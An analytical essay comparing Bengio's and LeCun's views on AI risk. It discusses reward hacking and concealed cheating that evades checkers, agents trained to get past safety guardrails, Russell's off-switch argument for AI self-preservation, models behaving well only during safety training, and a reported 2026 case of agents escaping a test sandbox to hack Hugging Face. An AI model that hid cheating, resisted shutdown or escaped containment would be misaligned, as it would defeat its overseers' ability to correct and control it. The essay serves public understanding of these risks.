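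A checker that caught every deleted test would reduce the reward for crude cheating to zero but leave the reward for disguised cheating at 0.8. For honesty to earn a higher reward, the checker would have to catch more than 70% of disguised cheats. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a mathematical study of this problem, finds that penalties for detected cheating can lead an agent to switch from open to concealed cheating on tasks it is not confident it can solve, unless the monitor rarely misses concealed cheating.

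Bengio applies the same reasoning to other misbehavior. A system trained to reach goals may develop the instrumental goal of avoiding replacement, and agents with overlapping goals may do better by working together. In February 2026, at the launch of the latest International AI Safety Report, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

Bengio expects this kind of cheating to become more severe as AI improves, because a stronger system is better at finding ways to earn its reward. He presents this as a hypothesis. Developers can respond with better checkers or by rewarding honest reports of failure, but his explanation can't establish whether their checking will improve faster than the agents' cheating.

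### Whether precaution forbids too much

A rule against doing anything that might end in catastrophe would forbid a great deal, because with some imagination people can connect almost any new technology to a disaster. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die before AI helps to find a cure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it rules out inaction as well as action.

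Bengio comes closest to answering this when he discusses Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. He replies that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. His argument also doesn't depend on infinite losses, because many smaller disasters would be unacceptable. So he is asking for precautions against dangers backed by a serious scientific case, which excludes most of the dangers people can imagine.

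He also wants to restrict only some kinds of AI. In 2023 he suggested banning autonomous systems more powerful than GPT-4 while letting research on disease and climate continue. Today that ban would cover the leading companies' main products, though it sounded narrow at the time. He accepts that slowing down could delay a cure for cancer, but thinks it worth finding one "a bit later".

A rough calculation partly supports Bengio. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A delay that lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points would save 400 million of today's eight billion people on average, enough to justify waiting about 13 years. A one-point reduction would save 80 million, enough to justify less than three years. A delay of a year or two therefore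 looks worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, and Bengio is right that nobody needs a precise probability to defend it. An indefinite delay is harder to justify unless the risk is much higher or future generations count as well. The calculation also assumes that people use the time to make AI safer.

His recent statements go further. In a podcast interview summarized in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), he said that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. By October he was rejecting any level of catastrophic risk. Taken literally, that revives the objection, because nobody can prove that an advanced AI carries no risk, not even the one he is trying to build. His position makes more sense as a complaint that companies are imposing a danger on everyone when a safer way of building AI may exist,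 so it matters a good deal whether one does.

### Scientist AI

Bengio wrote in 2024 that if governments and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid experiments that might produce uncontrolled AI. He doesn't expect perfect coordination, so he also wants a technical solution. He had the outline of one by May 2023, when he wrote that the safest AI he could imagine would have "no agency at all". He and his colleagues developed the idea, which they named Scientist AI, in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

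Scientist AI would estimate how probable a statement is, given the evidence. One part, a world model, would propose theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. A language model learns to write what a person might write, whereas Scientist AI would try to explain why the person wrote it. For example, an old advertisement that called cigarettes healthy would be much stronger evidence about the tobacco business than about smoking's effect on the lungs. The system will have no memory or goals, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. Without a goal, it should have nothing to gain from deceiving people or resisting a shutdown.

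Researchers could use it to suggest and assess hypotheses. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, also proposed using it as a guardrail for AI agents. The agent would submit each action in advance, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold that people had chosen. The estimate takes every plausible theory into account, weighted by its probability:

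P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose an AI agent tries to delete old files from a hospital's server, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm. Scientist AI estimates a 97% probability that the files are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of harming a patient. It estimates a 3% probability that some are the only copies of medical records, in which case the chance of harm is 60%. The total risk is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.6, or about 1.9%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that considered only the most likely theory would have reported 0.1% and allowed it. If the agent then checks the backups, and the probability that some files are unique falls to 0.1%, the risk drops to about 0.16% and the deletion can go ahead.

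Choosing the threshold is hard because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.16% risk, has about an 80% chance of causing harm at least once. Keeping that chance near 1% would require a threshold of about 0.001% per action, which would make the guardrail block the deletion even after the backup check.

A strict guardrail makes an agent less useful, and every check takes computing time, so competing companies would be tempted to loosen the guardrail or leave it out. Bengio hopes eventually to build agents on top of Scientist AI, and he thinks they might be more capable than current ones because they would reason better. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice nonprofit that interviewed him, noted that not everyone is convinced.

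Critics can also object that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user can repeatedly ask it which next step is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer and report what happened. Together, the user and the predictor pursue a goal, even though the predictor has none. Bengio made a similar point in 2023 about AutoGPT, a program that easily turned a chatbot into an agent able to act on the internet. A responsible operator could have the predictor check each step for harm, but a malicious one would skip the check. Scientist AI is therefore a more promising answer to accidents than to misuse, which Bengio also fears.

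Even a careful operator could undermine the guardrail by training an agent against it. The same training pressure that favors disguised cheating would then favor actions whose danger Scientist AI underestimates. Its estimates would have to be accurate even in cases that a capable agent had found by searching for mistakes.

### LawZero and the call to leave the companies

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025), and later won a grant from the Gates Foundation. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentioned LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. In September the two countries promised LawZero funding,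 which it described as up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Bengio's figure of more than $200 million is about the same sum in US dollars.

LawZero plans to open a Berlin office and get computing power from the Canadian data center companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). It chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. Resisting government pressure may become harder now that two governments have promised it about seven times what its first donors gave. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has already presented the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms".

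So far LawZero has been more successful at winning support than at showing that its design works. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio said his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", and in October he wrote that he had never been more confident. But an inventor's confidence is weak evidence, and in May 80,000 Hours was still calling the proposal huge "if it will work". A convincing test would pit the guardrail against an agent that is as capable as the leading companies' best and trained to get past it. LawZero is only now acquiring the computing power to do its research at scale.

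Bengio addressed his October essay, published a week after he briefed the UN Security Council, to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He asked those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that safety teams there are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He rejected both the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and each American company's belief that it must get there before its rivals, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such a system safely. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described colleagues there as resigned to the race and focused on making their own work as safe as possible.

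If safety staff followed Bengio's advice to leave, the companies could have fewer people willing to object to a dangerous release. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and said he was not judging those who stay. His advice makes sense if safety staff have little influence where they are and could do more elsewhere. He has an interest in persuading them that they could do more elsewhere, since LawZero needs to hire the same people. He was open about this, writing that what LawZero and groups like it lack is "time, and people like you".

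## Why Yann LeCun rejects the warnings

LeCun agrees with Hinton and Bengio that machines will eventually be smarter than people. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, six weeks after the news of Hinton's resignation, he said there was "no question" about it (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). But he thought this was many years away, trusted experts to keep AI safe, and called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

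He defends that view with five claims. He says that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not make a machine want to dominate anyone. He also says that engineers can give machines objectives and limits that the machines cannot escape, and that they can make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. The greater danger, in his view, is that a few companies will control AI. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and a person could accept any one without the rest.

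### Language models as a dead end

In June 2026, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, LeCun granted that language models are useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding. But he saw no path from them to human-level intelligence, and he called people who see one "LLM-pilled", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. At Davos that January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had described current systems as "nowhere near" human level. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun went further and said language models would never reach it.

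His best-known argument is a short calculation. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and bases each choice on the tokens before it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each token, it gets through 100 tokens without one 37% of the time, and through 1,000 tokens only 0.004% of the time. LeCun made this argument in an online thread, which *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") reproduces. He wrote that training can lower the error rate but cannot eliminate the problem. Miranda (2026) calculated in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that even with one error per thousand tokens, the chance of a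 correct answer halves about every 700 tokens. LeCun concluded that developers need fluent models that don't generate text token by token.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. The formula gives every token the same chance of error, treats errors as independent and never lets the model repair one. LeCun has been open about independence. PPC Land quotes the words "assuming independence of errors" from his slides for a New York University seminar, and he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that this was a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

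If a system catches and fixes 95% of its mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.01 to 0.0005 per step, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 61%. The chance of success still falls exponentially as steps are added. At 10,000 steps the same system succeeds less than 1% of the time, and it would have to fix 99.5% of its mistakes to get back to 61%.

Frequent tests help even more. Suppose the system divides the 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100, has a reliable test for each block, and redoes any block that fails. With no other repairs, each block takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the job takes about 2,700 steps. A system that could test only the finished product would need about 23,000 attempts at the whole job.

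The chance of error also varies from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text gets longer. If an answer depends on 20 hard decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and the remaining tokens are nearly certain to be right, it is correct about 82% of the time whether it has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. The paper admits that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in its model on a single benchmark.

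Theoretical results support both sides. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that when a task earns a single score at the end, performance need not get worse with length, except to the extent that the model has learned long sequences less accurately. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defends a version of compounding, but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption fails for an agent that runs its program, reads the error message and corrects the faulty line.

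By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and agents often finished software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Such work takes far more than 1,000 tokens, and a single wrong step can ruin a proof, so LeCun's formula should apply especially strongly to mathematics. These results therefore refute the prediction that systems built on token-by-token generation must fail at long tasks. But mistakes are easiest to catch in mathematics and programming, because proof-checking programs can reject invalid steps and tests can reject faulty code. The results are weaker evidence about work such as surgery or diplomacy, where mistakes are harder to detect and sometimes impossible to undo.

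LeCun has adjusted his argument. In Seoul on October 12, he exempted mathematics and software from his description of AI as a replay of knowledge people already have, 박 reported. He said language models do well in these fields because the sequences are predictable, unlike most real-world information, Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. He now relies mainly on what machines can't do physically. AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do untrained, Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*.

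He explains the gap by the kind of data that machines learn from. In a debate covered by The Decoder, he said that a large language model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data, about 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes. (At the 20 megabytes per second that The Decoder gives for the optic nerve, the total would be closer to 10¹⁵.) Yet the child learns within months that objects fall and keep existing when out of sight. By these figures, children take in at least as much data as the models do, but of a different kind, so the comparison is better evidence that text leaves a lot out than that neural networks learn badly.

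Training on video does not automatically close the gap, because nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, whereas a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. For a video of a car approaching a junction, it might predict that the car will turn and ignore how the leaves move. Adam Brown, the DeepMind physicist who debated LeCun, replied that simple training rules can produce complex abilities, much as evolution did. Brown pointed to models that solved Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and he saw no sign that progress was leveling off.

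LeCun may yet be right that human-level intelligence requires a new design, but that is less reassuring than it seems. An AI could break into a computer network without being able to load a dishwasher, and Bengio's argument requires it to match people only at AI research. LeCun is also trying to build the missing kind of system himself, and if he succeeds, this reassurance will no longer apply.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

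LeCun thinks people who fear that AI will seize power are attributing their own instincts to it. In a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans evolved a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate others, but AI never had to evolve. They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In 2023 LeCun called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines".

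LeCun's argument is a good answer to anyone who infers ambition from intelligence alone, since plenty of brilliant people have no desire to run anything. But Hinton and Bengio don't rely on that inference. They fear instrumental goals, which require only a task and the ability to plan. Other researchers challenged LeCun on this point in 2019. Bengio also thinks that language models pick up self-preserving behavior from human writing, even though they never evolved.

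LeCun's own plans also complicate his argument that machines would lack a drive for self-preservation because they did not evolve. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) suggests giving robots built-in equivalents of pain, hunger and "instinctive fears", which would register physical damage or a low battery. It also mentions drives to be curious and to have an observable effect on the world. These features make sense for a robot that has to learn by exploring, but a machine that avoids damage and keeps itself powered has a limited drive for self-preservation, whether it evolved or not. LeCun could reply that engineers would add stronger drives, such as distress at human pain. Safety would then depend on engineers choosing the right drives, and the absence of evolution would not guarantee it.

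LeCun also argued in the debate with Brown that only autonomous systems could be dangerous and that language models cannot truly plan. Agents built on language models have since become ordinary products.

### Objectives and limits that a machine cannot escape

The 2022 paper describes the design that LeCun calls objective-driven AI, the name he used in his slides of July 2023 (LeCun (2023) called the whole system a "modular cognitive architecture"). He presented it as a position paper and said that almost all of its ideas came from other people. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* counts six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other parts for each task. The remaining three do the planning:

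1. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the state that each action would lead to, sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
3. The cost module gives every predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
4. The actor revises the plan to reduce the total, and repeats this until it settles on a low-cost plan.

The agent then carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have long used this loop, but in LeCun's version the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function.

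The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ·ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ·TCⱼ(s)

The intrinsic costs, ICᵢ, are the hard-wired drives. The trainable costs, TCⱼ, estimate future intrinsic costs so that the agent doesn't have to simulate the distant future every time. The configurator chooses the weights u and v. LeCun wrote that the intrinsic costs "must be immutable", since otherwise the agent's behavior might collapse or drift.

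Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kitchen robot has to bring a knife to the cook. It picks the route with the lowest score, which is the time in seconds plus 1,000 times the probability of injuring someone. The direct route takes 10 seconds and carries a 2% risk, for a score of 10 + 20 = 30. A route around the table takes 18 seconds and carries a 0.1% risk, for a score of 19, so the robot goes around. The injury term is the guardrail, and it applies whenever the robot chooses an action, even in a kitchen it has never seen. In Seoul, LeCun asked how anyone could make sure that a system acts safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions, which is a fair question for companies that now sell agents.

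*Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a mostly sympathetic analysis, argues that explicit plans would also make an agent's intentions much easier to inspect, provided people can understand the states in its world model. It notes that LeCun leaves the safety terms unspecified.

The details of the 2022 design make "cannot escape" hard to defend. The design adds the penalty for injury to other terms in a sum, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If the penalty were 5,000 for failing to deliver the knife and 1,000 for an injury, the robot would accept a plan certain to injure someone whenever no other plan worked. Engineers could make the limit absolute, but then they would have to choose a threshold, as Bengio does.

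Making the intrinsic costs immutable also protects less than it appears to. The costs stay fixed, but the configurator sets their weights, and a drive with a weight near zero has little effect. The agent calculates the costs from a state supplied by its perception and world model, both of which change as it learns. If the robot fails to recognize a child under a blanket as a person, the rule against injuring people won't protect the child, even though the rule hasn't changed. And because planning is slow, LeCun proposes that the agent turn practiced skills into reflexes. It then acts without consulting the world model or the cost, so the guardrail affects how a reflex is trained but doesn't check the actions it produces.

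The hardest part is writing down what people care about. LeCun suggests drives that make human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. A capable planner could earn praise by flattering people or reduce visible pain by sedating them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that the design therefore has an unsolved alignment problem, meaning nobody has shown how to give it the goals its makers intend. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies that changes to the architecture might solve it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and his colleagues, raises a worry about loopholes in safety rules that applies here too.

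Bengio and LeCun both propose guardrails that rely on predicting the harm an action would do. Bengio's would be a separate system with no goals, whereas LeCun's is part of the agent. In LeCun's design, a mistake in the agent's world model would therefore affect the planner and the guardrail in the same way.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs (for Advanced Machine Intelligence), now has to show that the design works. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. At VivaTech, he said that Meta had drawn its research laboratory into the short-term aims of its language model teams and that there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that AMI Labs raised €1 billion in venture capital in a single day. That is several times what governments have promised Bengio's LawZero. The company is building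 world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. The investment gives LeCun a financial interest in the failure of language models, though he held his views on them before he had a company to fund.

In 2022 LeCun expected the design and training of world models to be the main obstacle to real progress in AI "over the next decades". His third claim remains a research proposal until someone builds a capable objective-driven agent and tries hard to get past its limits. The proposal is reasonable, but he sometimes speaks as if it had already succeeded.

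### Safety through gradual engineering

LeCun thinks it makes little sense to demand proof that a technology is safe before anyone has invented it. In 2023 he compared the demand to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers later built turbojets and made them extremely reliable. He added that advanced AI would run in a data center with an off switch, and that if its makers realized it was unsafe, "you just don't build it".

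The history of jets shows both the strength and the limits of the comparison. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, varied the pressure until it burst, and traced the failure to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed their designs. No committee could have worked this out in 1930. But the engineers could learn from the crashes only because the damage was limited, which is why Bengio won't rely on trial and error with AI.

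LeCun argues that AI improves gradually, and at different speeds in different fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. If he is right, smaller accidents will come first and engineers will have time to respond. He told an audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that better safeguards can contain the risk of cyberattacks. At VivaTech he said that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those problems too.

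In his interview with Forlini on October 1, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with AI agents, including the Hugging Face attack, because they were "totally preventable". He also said that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Both statements may be correct, but the second undermines his earlier assurance that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe, because laboratories that don't understand cybersecurity may fail to prevent such incidents.

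An AI agent, unlike a turbojet, can also learn to exploit gaps in its safety tests if doing so earns a reward. And gradual progress could speed up sharply if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. LeCun's forecast may still be right, but the history of aviation isn't enough to show that it is.

LeCun's favorite comparison, aviation, doesn't support leaving safety to manufacturers. Regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft, and an airline cannot carry passengers in it without certification. LeCun has said that AI needs proper safety standards, but in 2023 he rejected rules that would stall development and keep research "under lock and key", and he later opposed California's SB 1047. A government could leave research free and still require tests before release. Hinton is asking for roughly that, and the aviation comparison supports him on this point.

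### Open weights and control by a few companies

LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. Every assistant has biases, as every newspaper does, so he wants people to have a wide choice of them. Otherwise, a handful of companies on the American west coast or in China would decide what much of the world reads. Open weights let a university or a small country adapt a model to its own language and laws without asking the company that built it.

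He pressed this view inside Meta. By his account, he and the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently in weekly leadership debates for releasing the weights of its Llama 2 model, until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. In October 2023, on the eve of the first global AI safety summit, LeCun signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness organized through Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

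LeCun is now chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to build a large shared model through federated learning. Participants in different countries train copies of the model on their own data and combine what the copies learn, without sending the data to a central server. Hinton came to fear digital intelligence because copies can pool their learning in this way. LeCun wants to use this pooling to keep any single company from owning the shared model.

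In June 2026 LeCun attacked US limits on foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, two advanced models from Anthropic. Kitson reports that he compared the restrictions to a ban on the printing press and described them as a use of American power, though he doubted they would have much effect. He accepted safety measures but not "blocking the spread of knowledge". He dislikes Anthropic, so his defense of access to its products suggests that he holds the principle sincerely.

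LeCun said at VivaTech that language models spread knowledge and don't generate it, though four months later he made an exception for mathematics and software. The printing press is an imperfect comparison because AI agents can also carry out actions that a book can only describe.

His attacks on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have become personal. In April, Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) quoted him as saying that Amodei was ignorant of how technological revolutions affect employment. In October he told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" and "crazy". He also said that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI. He thinks company heads who say AI could kill everyone are frightening the public and damaging their own industry.

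On November 22 LeCun reposted a video of Amodei testifying to the US Senate and accused him of exaggerating dangers to outlaw open models and keep control for himself. The testimony dated from July 2023, as 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) ("Turing Award winner's sharp verdict on Anthropic's chief") pointed out. Amodei testified that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model is willing to do, but can do none of these things after an uncontrolled release. His argument isn't wrong just because Anthropic would profit from a ban on its open competitors.

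LeCun has a better case when he says that Amodei has been doing this since GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, withheld the full version of that language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false news. Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of its output out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size, which OpenAI had already released, scored 6.72, so withholding the larger model had protected the public from very little. The episode shows that developers can overestimate a danger, but GPT-2 could barely sustain an argument for a page, so it is a poor guide to models that can break into computer systems.

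The strongest reply to LeCun is that nobody can recall published weights. When outsiders find a flaw in an open model, its developer can correct the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Open weights also undermine his other proposals. He says that developers can fine-tune a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it again to comply. He wrote in 2022 that an agent's intrinsic costs must be safe from "external modifications", but the owner of an open copy could modify them. Open models do spread power more widely, and for today's weaker models that benefit may well outweigh the misuse. But LeCun hopes to build far more capable machines, and if he published their weights, he could not prevent people from removing their safety limits.

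## The claims on which they differ, and why shared evidence has not settled them

LeCun and Bengio argued publicly about instrumental goals in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. LeCun had posted a Facebook link to a Scientific American article in which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador denied that intelligence produces a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell and others replied in the comments, and Bengio tried to work out where everyone stood. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread, which is still one of the best guides to the dispute because the participants had to answer each other and admit which points they accepted.

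### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell imagined a robot with no hatred, ambition or built-in survival instinct, whose only reward comes from delivering coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that would "switch off" the person. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 and the person would stop the robot with probability p. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button however small p is, a result Russell called "a simple mathematical observation".

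LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world", where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He made five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself.
2. Competent designers would put safeguards into the objective.
3. They would also keep a way to add new ones when the machine did something unforeseen.
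4. Any machine, however intelligent, is open to physical attack.
5. A second machine built only to neutralize a rogue one would always win, given similar computing resources.

The second reply solves the problem as Russell stated it. If designers add a penalty L for harming the person, pressing the button yields 1 − L, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever L is greater than p. Since p can't exceed 1, a penalty of 10 always works. But Zador, who was defending LeCun, raised a case the penalty doesn't cover. He said an all-powerful robot would have many ways to survive without killing anyone, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he wanted to avoid this too. The force field harms nobody, so the robot incurs no penalty, but people can no longer stop the robot.

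The first reply works for a single cup of coffee but not for a task with no end. Another participant had already given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Such an AI would always have a reason to keep running.

Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −1, and that the owner knows which. If the robot disables its off switch and carries out the plan, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone, the owner will stop it when the plan is worth −1, so the expected value is 0.6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, but only while it is uncertain and the owner is a good judge. Bengio liked the approach, and his later proposal, Scientist AI, also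 relies on uncertainty about harm.

LeCun suggested that if an AI became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, people could build an equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which is trained to spot the fakes that another part of the network produces. Bengio, in whose laboratory these networks originated, replied that such discriminators tend to be biased and that training a system against a fixed one doesn't work.

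### What each side conceded

LeCun conceded more in this thread than his recent interviews suggest. He accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He also said that designing good objectives is hard and that there would "no doubt" be mistakes.

Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have much more control over machines than over other people, because they can design and train a machine's objectives. He also thought machines would not surpass people soon. Zador agreed that nobody had solved value alignment, the problem of making a machine's goals match human ones. Russell conceded the least, but he acknowledged that Facebook had replaced a bad objective.

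LeCun himself had raised Facebook as an example of successful correction. He said the company, then his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and, about two years earlier, had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his own point, since capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions. Both were right, because Facebook did correct the mistake, but only after using the bad objective on the public. Its software also could not have resisted the change.

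LeCun said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system that has a bad objective, is powerful enough to threaten humanity, and somehow cannot be modified. He thought existential threats had to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, because oil companies were not founded to heat the planet. Bengio suspected that they also had different standards of safety, and that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem while Russell was not.

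Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, later complained that both sides had missed the real question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that training produces power-seeking behavior. Russell had shown that power-seeking can happen, and Zador thought killing everyone would be optimal only in vanishingly rare cases, but neither had a way to estimate how often a real system would seek power.

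### What remains in dispute

At the time of the 2019 exchange, nobody had an agent like today's to examine. LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said designers trained a system in advance to optimize an objective, and it then did its job "with no regards to the objective", so it could not depart from what it had learned.

Bengio gave the opposite account in September 2026. He said that developers use rewards only to adjust the network during training, but that the system afterward behaves as if rewards were still coming, because training has favored behavior that takes results into account. He thinks this is how a system can come to protect itself without being given a goal of survival. LeCun argued in 2019 that any such instrumental goals would be much weaker than built-in ones. He asked why, if they weren't, orangutans and other non-social animals don't try to dominate.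 His point about orangutans is fair, but AI systems differ in being trained on human writing and rewarded for completing long tasks.

The laureates also disagree about whether people will have time to correct failures. LeCun compared future mistakes to those of early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts. Bengio replied at the end of the thread that more powerful agents exploit a flawed objective more easily and that each failure then does more damage, which leaves little time to react. Suppose the damage from a typical failure doubles every six months and a government takes two years to put a rule into effect. Failures will by then be 16 times as damaging as the ones the rule was designed for. Gradual progress is therefore reassuring only if people correct problems faster than the problems grow.

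LeCun said in 2019 that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Hinton now thinks society has a couple of years to adapt, while LeCun still believes robots need an entirely new kind of system. This disagreement about timing makes their other disagreements worse. Someone who expects thirty years of small accidents can reasonably trust engineers to learn from them, but two years would be too short for that.

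### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed environment during a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this in a blog post. All three laureates have since responded to the same kind of evidence, which is unusual in this dispute.

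LeCun blamed badly built containment. Forlini notes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a similar view and called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

Bengio blames training that rewards undetected cheating. He doesn't deny that cybersecurity matters, and he says his explanation does not excuse the developers. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies the same explanation to the incident and adds that alignment training may not be enough to prevent a recurrence. An agent that can tell safety training from ordinary work may learn to follow the rules only during safety training. This would explain how a model can discuss a safety rule sensibly and then break it.

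The economist Daron Acemoglu also blames training. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) compares the most advanced models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes. LeCun had asked in 2019 why anyone would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes. Acemoglu's answer is that companies train their models to score well on imperfect measures, such as user approval and the number of tasks completed. But people can accept Bengio's diagnosis without sharing his priorities or his fear of extinction. Acemoglu warns against treating the prevention of rogue superintelligence as the whole problem of making AI serve society, and he would confine models to narrow jobs.

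Hinton recalled that people used to treat the idea of rogue agents communicating with one another as science fiction. "It's all happened," he said, as Constantin reported. His interview appeared on October 13, one day after LeCun told reporters in Seoul that AI taking over the world was only science fiction, according to 박. These are different predictions. Agents have cooperated to attack a company, so Hinton's side deserves some credit for the first, but that is still far from taking over the world.

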